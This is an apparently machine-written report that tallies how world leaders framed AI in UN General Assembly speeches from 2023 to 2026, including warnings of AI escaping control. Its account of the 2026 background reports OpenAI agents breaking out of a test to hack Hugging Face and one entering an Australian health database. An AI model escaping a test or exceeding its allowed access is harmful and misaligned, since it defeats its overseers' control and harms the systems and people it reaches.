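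The difference between 122 and 128 may be partly due to wording, since a count of countries might leave out the European Union, the Holy See and Palestine. That would explain at most three of the six. The rest must come from late additions, a different rule or mistakes. Six speeches are only three percentage points, so the trend is much the same with either figure.

The figures on climate change are harder to reconcile. UN News reported that Rahman said more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. But Summer said that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate challenges, which would be around 140 delegations, more than the 128 that discussed AI.

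In Xinhua's version of the same remark, more delegations mentioned AI than spoke on "climate change and human rights". If Rahman meant delegations that raised both subjects, he and Summer could both be right, because fewer speakers would mention both than would mention climate change. Alternatively, Summer's "climate challenges" may have included storms, droughts and rising seas, which a search for "climate change" could miss. Until someone publishes the underlying counts, the claim that AI overtook climate change in 2026 is not reliable enough to repeat.

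### What the rise means

Some of the rise since 2023 could be due to the counters using different rules, but this can't explain a large part of it. For the share in 2023 to match that of 2026, about 129 delegations would have had to mention AI in 2023, and Digital Watch would have missed more than 90 of them. But it found nine of the 11 delegations that Peltz named. Even the lower 2026 figure of 122 is nearly three times the best estimate for 2023.

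The increase also fits with events. The next large rise after ChatGPT came between 2024 and 2026, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a tense background to the 2026 debate. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, during the general debate, the Security Council met to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

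Some of the mentions came from delegations welcoming the AI bodies and agreements that the UN has been setting up. In 2023 Singapore, South Korea, Monaco, Slovenia and Spain supported the advisory body on AI that Guterres was about to appoint. In 2024 Sweden and Sierra Leone mentioned AI in connection with the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted that month. A delegation is counted for a polite sentence about a new UN body even if its government has no particular view on AI.

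Many of the mentions were probably short, too. In 2023, 94 speakers raised digital topics of any kind, and those topics took up 2.51% of the words in the debate, according to Digital Watch Observatory. If the speeches were as long as the 2014 average, that is about 75 words for each of the 94, or perhaps three sentences. Those words also covered subjects other than AI, including digital development, which came up in 44 speeches, and cybersecurity, which came up in 23. No comparable figure seems to exist for 2026, so it is unclear whether the time leaders spent on AI grew as fast as the number who mentioned it.

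The count includes mentions of AI whatever their tone, so the rise does not show that leaders became more afraid. In 2023, Ethiopia's deputy prime minister asked for AI to be used responsibly and for the benefit of humanity, while Somalia's prime minister called the threats from it "terrifying". Each counts as one mention. Trump's 2026 speech, which mocked people who think AI will kill everyone, presumably also counts towards the 128.

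## Was AI mostly a development, security or rights issue in these speeches?

Of the three, AI was mostly a development issue, though about as many speakers treated it as a question of governance, meaning who should make the rules. In 2025 at least 40 delegations linked AI to growth, skills or access, and at least 37 to governance. Only 16 raised weapons, cyberattacks or other security matters, and 11 raised rights. In 2023 governance was well ahead of every other theme. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown for 2026, although Xinhua reported that Rahman said at the close that many leaders had framed AI as a question of governance.

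### The four frames

A speaker uses the development frame when connecting AI with growth, jobs, skills, public services or unequal access to the technology. In 2025, for example, Nigeria said that AI must stand for "Africa included".

The security frame covers weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI in war or in keeping the peace. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made a fuller argument than most in 2023. He said AI-driven weapons shorten the time leaders have to decide and may leave humans out of the decision altogether, so a clash nobody intended could begin or escalate. He also thought AI made nuclear escalation more likely.

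The rights category covers surveillance, discrimination, privacy, disinformation, threats to democracy and harm to children. Iceland told the Assembly in 2023 that human rights and freedoms are for individuals, not automated bots. In 2025 it added that mass-producing AI-driven disinformation is not an exercise of free speech.

The governance frame covers who should make rules for AI and whether there should be any, so it includes both support for rules and opposition to them. Bahrain asked for an international convention in 2025, and Trump told the 2026 debate that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Governance is separate from the other three frames because a government may want rules out of fear of weapons or of being left behind, or for reasons it never gives. Many speakers asked for rules without saying what the rules should prevent.

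The counts below come from summaries of the speeches, so they are minimums. One speech can use several frames. A general wish that AI should serve humanity counts towards none of them, and a demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons counts as security only. The remark has to concern AI or autonomous weapons. Kenya, for example, said in 2025 that technological disruption was outpacing governance, but it is not counted because Digital Watch doesn't connect the remark with AI. Warnings of catastrophe are a separate frame and are not in these totals.

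### 2023

Digital Watch listed 38 delegations that raised AI in 2023, but its digest includes no remarks from four of them (Cameroon, Canada, Lesotho and Nicaragua). The table therefore also uses the longer record in Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)* (2023), which links seven more delegations to AI.

| Frame | Among the 38 on the list | Among the seven others | Total of 45 |
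|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 24: Barbados, Bulgaria, Chile, Germany, Holy See, Iceland, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, Malta, Monaco, Nepal, New Zealand, North Macedonia, Philippines, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States, Venezuela | 3: Morocco, Slovakia, Zambia | 27 |
| Development | 10: Andorra, Argentina, Germany, Israel, Italy, Nicaragua, Serbia, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | 5: Indonesia, Morocco, Turkmenistan, Uruguay, Zambia | 15 |
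| Security | 13: Antigua and Barbuda, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Holy See, Israel, Monaco, New Zealand, Philippines, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Singapore, Sweden, United Kingdom | 1: Ukraine | 14 |
| Rights | 8: Bulgaria, Holy See, Iceland, Israel, Lesotho, Philippines, Sweden, United Kingdom | 1: Slovakia | 9 |
| None of these | 5: Austria, Cameroon, Canada, Ethiopia, Somalia | 0 | 5 |

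Governance leads by a wide margin in every column. Eleven of the 24 delegations in the first row, including the United States, Japan and Venezuela, framed AI only as a governance issue. Many of them supported efforts already under way, such as the Secretary-General's advisory body or the G7's Hiroshima process on generative AI. Among the others, Spain was willing to host a future AI agency, and South Korea planned a Global AI Forum.

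Whether security or development comes first depends on which countries are counted. Security leads 13 to 10 on the original list, but development leads 15 to 14 when the seven others are added. Five of those seven spoke of AI as a means of development, and all five are outside Europe and North America. Zambia, for instance, wanted AI in healthcare and agriculture. Brief remarks like this are easy to miss, so the original list probably understates development.

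Some leaders who discussed AI and development warned of harm. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, said that machines had once replaced physical labour but could now replace the human intellect, which might devastate the job market. Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel was much more hopeful and imagined robots caring for the elderly and an end to scarcity, though he also listed lost jobs, crime and the manipulation of minds among AI's dangers. Sweden and Israel are the only delegations in all four rows.

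Some entries are uncertain. Digital Watch's short digest attributes concern about autonomous weapons to India, but the longer record names Singapore and not India, so someone may have mixed up the two. The digest also credits Austria with a resolution on such weapons, but in the longer record Costa Rica announces it, together with Austria and Mexico. Counting India and Austria would raise the security count on the original list from 13 to 15. Digital Watch also remarked on China's curious silence about digital matters that year, although China did raise AI.

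The longer record shows that Austria and New Zealand did refer to AI, as did six delegations that the shorter lists missed. That raises the minimum for 2023 from 39 delegations to 47, or 24% of the speeches, slightly more than the overlap between the lists had suggested.

Digital Watch's 2023 totals for digital development (44 speeches), cybersecurity (23) and human rights (six) cover all digital topics, so they don't show how often speakers treated AI as a development, security or rights issue. El Salvador's agreement with Google on public services counts as digital development, and Moldova's complaint about Russian cyberattacks counts as cybersecurity, but neither is about AI. Digital Watch found 38 delegations talking about AI, fewer than the 44 speeches on digital development.

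### 2024

Evidence of how delegations framed AI in 2024 is limited. Just Security and Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79* (2024) together identify what 17 delegations said about AI, fewer than half of the 39 or more that mentioned it. Ten of the 17 used the governance frame, seven used development and five used rights.

The main development argument that year was about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that a few companies, mostly in the global North, were building an "oligopoly of knowledge", and he asked for AI that reflected the diversity of developing countries. Lazarus Chakwera of Malawi complained that AI gave some nations unfair advantages over others. Türkiye wanted equal access to breakthroughs such as AI, and the Maldives wanted to use AI in health and education.

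Peru, Greece and the United States warned that AI-made disinformation could weaken elections and public trust. Just Security discusses those remarks under a heading about existential threats, but they count here as a rights issue because the harm they describe is to democracy. Chile spoke about discrimination, saying AI often perpetuates existing biases, and asked for traceable algorithms and audits of the data.

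Neither source names a delegation that raised AI in war, probably because Just Security's review is selective and the Digital Watch report covers only the first of the six days. Ireland, for example, spoke about autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Digital Watch Observatory's summary of the whole debate.

### 2025: access and skills

Digital Watch published a report on each of the six days of the 2025 debate. Together with a few passages from Reaching Critical Will's index, these reports link 72 delegations to AI. The minimum for that year is therefore 72 of 191 speeches (38%), rather than the 15 found in reports on only part of the debate. This is close to the 78 estimated from the third day alone.

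Forty of the 72 used the development frame. By a fairly strict reading, 19 of those spoke about unequal access or the danger of falling behind. On the first day, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan said that countries lacking the means to build and use AI had to catch up, and Uzbekistan proposed a way for states to exchange working models for healthcare, education and culture, according to Digital Watch. Egypt wanted more access for developing countries. Bangladesh feared that a generation would feel excluded if the benefits of AI were not shared fairly. Grenada described a world in which some children walk miles to fetch water while others use AI in their lessons.

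The other 21 mostly described what AI could do for growth or promoted their existing projects. Estonia had a programme called the AI Leap to give students and teachers the best available tools. Guyana was building a very large data centre, and Italy was opening a hub to work with hundreds of African start-ups. Israel offered its AI technology to Arab and Muslim governments willing to cooperate with it. The total of 40 includes all of these as development remarks, but a government promoting its data centre is making a different argument from one asking for help to get online.

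Some delegations combined the argument about access with a demand for rules. Digital Watch reports that Malawi said on the last day that AI could improve health, education and growth, but risked deepening inequality and undermining security without clear governance. It wanted a global framework open to all nations. Poorer states have a practical reason to combine the two, since they are unlikely to have much influence over AI companies on their own but each have a vote in the General Assembly.

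### 2025: rules

Governance came up in 37 speeches, partly because the Assembly had just created two AI bodies in August 2025: an international scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss rules. Eight delegations, including Guyana and Zimbabwe, welcomed one or both.

Others wanted more than panels and meetings. According to Digital Watch, Côte d'Ivoire called for binding universal standards and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Digital Watch also reports that Singapore said AI could help with conflict prevention and peacekeeping but needed guardrails, and that Cuba wanted countries to agree on common norms at the UN as soon as possible. Cuba's minister also attacked the "dictatorship of the algorithm", meaning the control a few multinational companies have over what people see, read and hear.

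The 37 calls for global governance of AI differed considerably in what they sought. Latvia wanted governments to act quickly to make AI safer without halting progress. The European Union, which already has a law on AI, wanted other countries to be as ambitious. Cuba and China would presumably not welcome rules modelled on the EU's, which emphasise democracy. A government that calls for global governance reveals little about its position unless it also says who should govern.

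### 2025: rights and children

Eleven delegations framed AI as a rights issue. Estonia said that AI must serve human dignity, development and human rights, and the Central African Republic proposed a global charter on digital governance and ethical AI. According to Digital Watch, the United Kingdom said that AI was helping governments consolidate repression and that authoritarian states were manipulating language models so that chatbots repeat their propaganda.

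In remarks printed by Reaching Critical Will, Archbishop Paul Richard Gallagher of the Holy See said that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour" and that no gain in efficiency could justify violating dignity. He also asked for regulation, so the speech counts towards governance as well.

Children were a prominent subject on the fourth day, as Digital Watch Observatory noted, but much of what speakers said was about social media. Greece named children's mental health among the dangers of AI without safeguards, along with disinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few corporations. It directed its harshest criticism, about an "unsupervised experiment" on children's brains, at platforms with addictive feeds. Andorra and Tonga talked about protecting children online and don't appear to have mentioned AI when they did. Counting every remark about digital rights would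 give a total well above 11.

### Autonomous weapons

Sixteen delegations framed AI as a security issue in 2025, and six of them raised autonomous weapons or military AI: Costa Rica, Micronesia, Mozambique, San Marino, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. At least ten had raised autonomous or AI-driven weapons in 2023. Croatia and Latvia also spoke of drones in 2025, with or without AI, and counting them would bring the 2025 figure to eight.

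Costa Rica asked for a binding treaty on weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and said that no algorithm should make life-and-death decisions. San Marino also insisted on human control, and Saudi Arabia wanted international law to regulate these weapons. Ukraine, which is using drones in war, said that rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 2023 debate, it had also said that people could train AI to fight long before it learned to help humanity.

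In 2023 the Holy See asked for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's index of references to weapons and war in every 2025 speech includes long passages from the Holy See on nuclear arms and military spending, but nothing on autonomous weapons. The Vatican probably had other priorities that year, with wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Sudan, and is unlikely to have changed its position.

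The same is likely true of many other governments. In 2025, 156 states voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, five voted against and eight abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against such weapons. The votes in favour far outnumber the six speeches. Diplomats negotiate about these weapons in specialised meetings, so a president with 15 minutes in the general debate can leave the subject to them.

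Not every security remark was a warning. In 2025, the United States said it would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons.

### A forecast for 2025

In August 2025 Javier Surasky, who had written about AI in the previous year's debate, forecast that models of governance, AI's environmental footprint and the digital divide would lead the discussion.

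He was right about two, since governance came up in 37 speeches and 19 delegations spoke about unequal access to AI. The proposals from China, Bahrain and Côte d'Ivoire, and the welcome for the new UN bodies, were also fairly literally about models of governance.

Only two of the 72 delegations raised AI's environmental footprint. Guyana said AI could make energy demand grow faster, and Bolivia worried that capitalism's misuse of AI would accelerate climate change. Guterres also said that new technologies could drain energy, strain ecosystems and intensify the race for critical minerals. Samoa, by contrast, said AI could help with the move to clean power.

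This is surprising, since climate change was one of the biggest subjects of the debate. The governments most worried about rising seas may have had little time left in their speeches for data centres, which are a small part of the problem. Lesotho even presented its renewable energy as a reason to build data centres there.

### 2026: control, accountability and fair access

For 2026 there are reports on individual speeches but no count of how many treated AI as a development, security or rights issue. The first day's coverage was mostly about controlling AI. Euronews' headline was *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Guterres calling the danger "technology without accountability". He wanted governments to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks,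 with independent oversight.

In 2026 Lula again criticized corporate power, more bluntly than he had in 2024. He said that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, and that failing to regulate them would be an "unforgivable historical omission". In 2024 he had complained mainly that poorer countries were shut out of AI, and now he also complained that nobody was in charge of the companies.

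Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry. He also wanted governments to be able to audit the models they use, so that they don't have to take the word of "a handful of private actors". In such an audit, independent experts examine a model and test how it behaves. The first demand supports the second, because people who have never built a large model will find it hard to check someone else's. Macron called for this oversight while also saying that France intended to take part in the race to build the most advanced systems. He limited his call for closer international cooperation to sensitive areas such as space, defence and cybersecurity.

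South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, talked mainly about who would benefit from AI. He said AI could bring new prosperity but would deepen inequality if countries were not prepared for it. He proposed a global AI hub in South Korea, where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would apply AI to climate change, health and food security. South Korea had made a similar point in 2023, when it asked for fair access, and in 2025, when it described a possible "dystopia" of polarisation and inequality.

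The article from Xinhua, China's state news agency, covers only a few speakers from one day, so it can't show how common these concerns were. Rahman's closing remarks cover the whole debate. He said that AI governance should be human-centred, inclusive and attentive to developing countries, and that it must prevent a new divide. But he was summing up for 194 delegations and had a diplomatic reason to include something for everyone. *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (News, 2026) describes the 2026 mentions as a sign of growing concern with the pace of the technology, containment and autonomous systems, but doesn't give a number for any of these concerns.

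### Whether the mix changed

Between 2023 and 2025 the share of AI speakers who used the development frame rose from a third to over half.

| Year | Delegations in the sources | Governance | Development | Security | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 | 27 (60%) | 15 (33%) | 14 (31%) | 9 (20%) |
| 2024 | 17 | 10 (59%) | 7 (41%) | 0 | 5 (29%) |
| 2025 | 72 | 37 (51%) | 40 (56%) | 16 (22%) | 11 (15%) |

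Governments that had already raised AI in 2023 were more likely to talk about it in terms of development in 2025. Of the 24 delegations that appear in the counts for both years, six used the development frame in 2023 and 12, or half, used it in 2025. Among the 48 delegations that appear only in 2025, the share was only slightly higher, at 28, or 58%. The figures therefore don't really support the explanation that the frame became more common because more developing countries began to talk about AI and brought their own concerns with them.

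Among the same 24 delegations, the number using a governance frame fell from 18 in 2023 to 12 in 2025, security from ten to five and rights from eight to four. These falls are less reliable than the rise in development. Digital Watch's staff worked with an AI system in both years, but the 2025 notes on each delegation's AI remarks seem to be shorter, which would lower every count even if the speeches had not changed. The average number of frames per delegation fell from 1.8 to 1.4.

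They would not make development rise, so that increase is probably real. But the daily reports for 2025 often have a standing heading for AI and development, and compilers may look harder for remarks that fit it. Someone could settle the matter by coding the official texts of the 24 delegations' speeches, of which there are only 48.

The three percentages for 2024 are based on too few speeches to include in the trend. For 2026, even the direction of change is unknown. With 128 delegations raising AI, the number of speeches about access could have risen while their share fell. The summer's incidents with AI agents gave leaders a new reason to talk about control, which comes up often in the speeches reporters quoted. But reporters favor what is new, so they are unlikely to quote a minister asking for help with digital skills on the fifth day of the debate.

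## Which leaders said AI could end or endanger humanity?

In the four general debates from 2023 to 2026, national speakers warned at least six times that AI could end or endanger humanity. Only two speakers, Oliver Dowden of Britain and Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel, both in 2023, said humans could die out or come under the control of machines. Two others, Robert Abela of Malta in 2023 and Donald Trump in 2026, brought up AI catastrophe to play it down.

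| Year | Strict warning | Other broad warning | Dismissive mention | Doubtful, left out of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Israel, United Kingdom | Monaco, Singapore | Malta | Iceland, Nicaragua, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, United States |
| 2024 | none found | none found | none found | Chile |
| 2025 | none found | North Macedonia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | none found | Bolivia, Ukraine |
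| 2026 | none found | none found | United States | Finland, Ukraine |

These are minimum counts, and the evidence for 2023 is much better than for later years. Transcripts are available for about half of the speakers who mentioned AI in 2023. The counts for other years rely mostly on summaries and press reports.

### An early joke by Boris Johnson

In September 2019, three years before ChatGPT, British prime minister Boris Johnson linked AI with the end of the human race. He spent much of his general debate speech on new technology, and asked whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for an ageing population or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He also joked that synthetic biology might put limbless chickens on people's tables.

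Johnson's line about killer robots is neither a warning nor a dismissal, though a search for "human race" would find it. He didn't claim that they were a real prospect, and he wasn't arguing against anyone who thought so. His serious worry was that governments would use technology for surveillance and censorship, and he said he was optimistic overall.

### 2023: Britain and Israel

Dowden, then deputy prime minister, gave the clearest warning in any of these debates. He said the main risks of the most advanced AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". Misadventure covers accidents, and misalignment means a system pursues the wrong goal. He said the most serious possibilities included AI undermining protection against biological threats, helping people carry out cyberattacks, or escaping human control.

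He answered anyone who thought this sensationalist or science fiction by quoting the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The word "extinction" came from that statement, but he endorsed it, saying that governments would ignore the expert consensus "at the peril of all of our citizens". "Losing control of the machines themselves" was his own phrase. Either passage is enough to make the speech a strict warning.

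He argued that nobody understands these systems well, and that their creators cannot explain why they do what they do or predict what they will do next. He added that the companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every way, and that some of their staff thought it was only a few years away.

Yet Dowden did not want AI development to stop. After mentioning the pleas of some experts earlier that year, he said, "I do not believe we can hold back the tide". He was probably referring to the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Dowden thought a delay was impossible because companies and countries were already racing, though someone who takes a risk of extinction seriously might be expected to consider one. He wanted governments to test the systems themselves, since companies "must not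 mark their own homework". He also said that AI could help with every problem on the Assembly's agenda.

In one published version of the speech, the AI revolution will "help to define the fate of humanity", and in another it "will define the fate of humankind". A search for "humanity" would find that line only in the first.

Earlier the same day, Netanyahu had said that AI-driven wars on "an unimaginable scale" disturbed him more than lost jobs or crime. He added that there was perhaps an even greater threat, that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He wanted the leading nations to deal with these dangers quickly and together, even as they competed.

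The table lists Netanyahu's statement as a strict warning because it is hard to see how humans would take control back from machines that controlled them. This is debatable, since he didn't say the loss of control would be permanent, and he hedged with "perhaps" and "eventually". The speech would otherwise still count as a broad warning because he mentioned wars of unimaginable scale. Most of the rest of his passage on AI was optimistic, and he said Israel was among the few nations that would lead the technology's development.

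### 2023: Monaco, Singapore and Malta

Prince Albert II of Monaco placed AI among the "existential threats that we are facing". He said it had immense potential for development but brought unprecedented risks for peace and security. He cited present harms, including cyberattacks on hospitals and the UN's humanitarian work, and asked whether a machine could decide on life and death.

Albert's examples are much milder than the word "existential" suggests. He may have used it loosely, as many leaders do, and the English is probably an interpreter's. In it, he compares AI with "the language of Aesop", a phrase that makes more sense in French, where *langue* means both "language" and "tongue". In the old story, Aesop serves tongues as both the best and the worst of foods. Still, Albert called AI an existential threat in his own voice, and the rule for a broad warning does not require him to explain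 how AI would do the damage.

Vivian Balakrishnan of Singapore warned that AI-driven weapons would force leaders to act in haste. He recalled that mutually assured destruction had restrained both sides in the Cold War, though there had been several close calls. The danger of nuclear escalation remained, he said, and AI in conflicts had "increased the risk exponentially". This counts as a broad warning, not just a demand for limits on autonomous weapons, because a nuclear war would kill people on an enormous scale.

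Abela, Malta's prime minister, took the opposite view. He said people often felt that society had lost control to technology, and that generative AI could strengthen this feeling. He said "deluded media headlines about the machines taking over" made matters worse, as did fears that AI would take jobs and make human effort obsolete. He wanted leaders to use AI for the public good and "not fear it as a coming catastrophe".

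Abela's mention of an AI takeover was dismissive, but he didn't dismiss every concern about AI. He expected it to have a huge effect on society, and said the effect could be positive if leaders made the right decisions. Malta had six AI pilot projects under way, in areas from healthcare to traffic. Abela also wanted more international cooperation, because the technology was changing too fast for countries to manage alone. Dowden, who spoke on the same day, also called for governments to work together, but unlike Abela, he thought the machines might take over.

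### 2023: doubtful cases and the count

Four other speeches come close to a broad warning:

- **United States.** Joe Biden spoke of AI's "enormous peril" and wanted to make sure that people govern the technology and that it does not govern them. He was describing an aim, in a passage about making AI safe before its release, and he did not say that machines might really take charge.
- **Nicaragua.** Foreign minister Denis Moncada said that scientific advances, including AI, were "weapons of mass destruction" in the hands of the malevolent. He was talking about science and technology as a whole, and may have meant the phrase as a figure of speech.
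- **Iceland.** Foreign minister Thórdís Gylfadóttir saw a "very real risk" of AI becoming a tool of destruction, but did not say how much it might destroy.
- **Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.** Only a summary connects its speech with AI as a human-induced disaster.

Other speeches used alarming words for smaller or unspecified dangers. Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia, spoke of a threat to humanity, but she meant competing narratives and disinformation. Giorgia Meloni of Italy said that more and more people would no longer be necessary, meaning that employers would not need them. Somalia's prime minister called the threats from AI terrifying but did not say what they were.

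At least two speeches in 2023 therefore contained strict warnings, which is 1.0% of the 195 speeches and 4.3% of the 47 known to have mentioned AI. Four contained broad warnings, counting the two strict ones, or 2.1% of all speeches and 8.5% of those 47. Adding the four doubtful speeches to the broad warnings would give eight, or 4.1% of all speeches and 17% of the 47. Malta's was the only dismissive mention of AI.

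Transcripts of the AI passages exist for 24 of the 47 delegations, and all four warnings come from those 24. If the other 23 gave warnings at the same rate, they would add about four more. The true number is probably lower, because people who collect passages on AI are less likely to overlook a dramatic one. Reading the official texts could settle the question in an afternoon or two.

### 2024: no clear warning from a government

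The summaries of the 2024 debate are a poor substitute for the speeches, judging by the 2023 debate. Digital Watch's short digest recorded only the British warning out of that year's four. Its entries for Israel cover freedom, preventing wars, and combining human and machine intelligence. Its entries for Monaco and Singapore mention ethics, military doctrine and the UN's advisory body on AI, but not the existential threat or nuclear escalation. The digest also omits Abela's complaint about the headlines, so a researcher relying on it would have counted no dismissals.

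The accounts of the 2024 debate contain no clear warning from any government, which is only weak evidence that nobody gave one. If four governments gave warnings and each had a one in four chance of getting into a summary, there would be about a 32% chance that all four were missing.

Biden raised AI again in his last speech to the Assembly. He warned of "profound risks" and said there might be "no greater test of our leadership" than how governments dealt with AI, according to Just Security. But the dangers he then described were disinformation and damage to elections, and he did not say that humanity was at risk.

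Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, came closer to such a warning. Just Security reports that he asked the Assembly to remember what he called Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that "a robot cannot harm humanity". Asimov's first law protects individual people, and the version about humanity is a "zeroth law" he added later. Boric's wording may suggest that he had the whole species in mind. But a rule against harming humanity is not a claim that AI might do so, and his practical demands were about biased algorithms. His speech is the one doubtful case for 2024.

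Some mentions of "control" concerned the danger of powerful people using AI that obeys them, rather than runaway machines. Digital Watch reported that Colombia, under Gustavo Petro, wanted public authorities to control AI because it feared a global oligarchy. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said that AI could become a "weapon of control", meaning that some people would use it to control others.

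The minimum count for 2024 is zero. Including Boric would make it one, or about 0.5% of all speeches and at most 2.6% of the 39 or more that mentioned AI.

### 2025: two broad warnings

Ralph Gonsalves, the prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, spoke much more clearly about the dangers of AI in 2025 than in 2023, judging by the summary of his 2023 speech. In the passage of the 2025 speech printed by Reaching Critical Will, he asked the Assembly to urgently take the lead on a global agreement to regulate AI, secure its benefits and prevent its "very harmful possibilities". He said the central question was "Will humanity control AI or will we allow AI to control us?"

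Gonsalves asked this instead of asserting it, and did not say that the control would be permanent, so the table does not count it as a strict warning. It counts as a broad one because the question makes sense only if he thought AI might control humanity. Biden's 2023 remark about technology governing people was similar, but it came at the end of a sentence about safety rules, while Gonsalves made the possibility his main reason for wanting an agreement. Another coder could reasonably put both speeches in the same column.

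According to Digital Watch, North Macedonia said that AI brought enormous opportunities but also "incalculable risks for civilisation", and wanted the Assembly to make AI a priority. A risk to civilisation is close enough to a risk to humanity to count as broad. But the quoted wording comes from a summary that an AI system helped to produce. The speech was mostly about other things, such as North Macedonia's long wait to join the European Union, and AI is not among the five main points that Digital Watch lists.

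Bolivia is a doubtful case. Digital Watch reports Bolivia's concern that capitalism's misuse of AI could accelerate climate change and "liquidate the planet". This summary could describe either a warning that AI would cause a catastrophe or Bolivia's familiar argument that capitalism is to blame for climate change, with AI as a new example.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the Assembly that the world was living through "the most destructive arms race in human history" because it now included AI, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2025). He expected drones to soon attack infrastructure and choose human targets by themselves, and he asked whether any place on earth would still be safe.

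An arms race worse than the nuclear one could cause mass death, which is a reason to count him. But he compared AI in weapons with nuclear weapons to show how urgent the rules are, and his question about safety began with weak international institutions and the lack of security guarantees. He also said that no human would be involved in such attacks "except the few who control AI systems", so some people would still be in charge, and the danger he described was that the wrong people would have the weapons. His warning fits the exclusion of autonomous weapons fairly well, so the minimum count leaves him out.

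A few other speakers in 2025 expressed alarm about AI without suggesting a catastrophe. Liechtenstein said AI was developing at lightning speed and largely unchecked, but named only risks to the social fabric. Ghana described AI, social media and the internet together as a potential threat to global peace and security.

Trump's proposal that year for an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons does not count either, because it did not present AI as a danger. A search for "AI" near "weapons" would still flag it.

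In 2025, at least two speeches gave broad warnings, or 1.0% of all 191 speeches and 2.8% of the 72 known to have mentioned AI. Counting Bolivia and Ukraine would double these shares to 2.1% and 5.6%. No strict warning has been confirmed, and no dismissive mention has been found. The fall from four broad warnings in 2023 to two in 2025 may not be real, because the 2023 digest missed so much and the 2025 count relies heavily on similar reports.

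### 2026: loss of control becomes a common subject

Leaders had more reason to worry about losing control of AI in 2026 than in any earlier year. Euronews attributed the attention to AI partly to incidents in which humans had lost control of the technology, and partly to warnings from people inside AI companies. The UN's new scientific panel on AI warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. A day before the debate opened, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Altoona Mirror's *World leaders diverge on AI at UN General Assembly* (2026) describes the panel's view more cautiously, as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm.

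Several leaders responded by asking for stronger controls, and Aguirre names Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland. Macron reportedly asked for audits and computing power, which is not a warning of catastrophe. Stubb's case is closer, because Finland and Norway had just led 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control. A government is unlikely to sign that unless it thinks control could be lost. But the countries adopted the declaration outside the general debate, and a demand for controls in a speech may refer to anything from children's chatbots to missiles, so Finland is a doubtful case.

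In 2026, Zelenskyy again talked about war. He told the Assembly that people needed to secure human control over machines soon, and warned that AI could increasingly determine what happens on the battlefield, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). In his 2025 scenario, a few people still controlled the AI systems, but this time he was worried about human control itself. This is closer to a strict warning, but he was talking about battlefields and not humanity as a whole, so Ukraine is a doubtful case in 2026 too.

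Trump's remark about people who say that AI will kill everyone is the only known dismissive mention from 2026. He made it less than an hour after Guterres opened the proceedings with a call for more oversight. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", Trump said of AI, according to Xinhua, but he added that the United States would watch the technology closely.

Trump argued that the people warning about AI had been wrong about global warming, so they were probably wrong about AI too. Even if he were right about their climate record, this would be a weak argument, because that record has no bearing on what AI systems can do or whether anyone can control them. He also misdescribed the critics, who in September 2026 included the heads of large AI companies, who were not known for predicting climate disaster. Abela had at least wanted other countries to work together on AI, while Trump rejected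 international control altogether.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the most dangerous kinds of AI, gave a much higher figure. He said dozens of leaders had called that week for urgent action against catastrophic risks from uncontrollable AI. He did not list them, and his statement appeared on 24 September, days before the debate ended. He also did not limit the claim to speeches in the debate, so "dozens" may include the 22 countries behind the declaration. He used the number to support his own proposals, which include licensing AI companies and halting some kinds of research.

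Press coverage so far includes no quotation from a national leader in the 2026 debate that clearly meets the rule. The minimum count is therefore zero strict or broad warnings and one dismissive mention among 194 speeches, 128 of which mentioned AI. The dismissive mention is 0.5% of all speeches and 0.8% of those that mentioned AI. Including Finland and Ukraine would give two broad warnings, or 1.0% and 1.6%.

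Zero is almost certainly too low. There would have been about 11 of the broad warnings if they were as common among AI speeches as in 2023, and about four at the lower rate of 2025. Leaders probably had not become less worried since 2025, given the summer's incidents with AI agents. Reporters covered the first day most closely, so a foreign minister's warning of extinction on the fifth day could easily have gone unreported.

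### How Britain's emphasis changed

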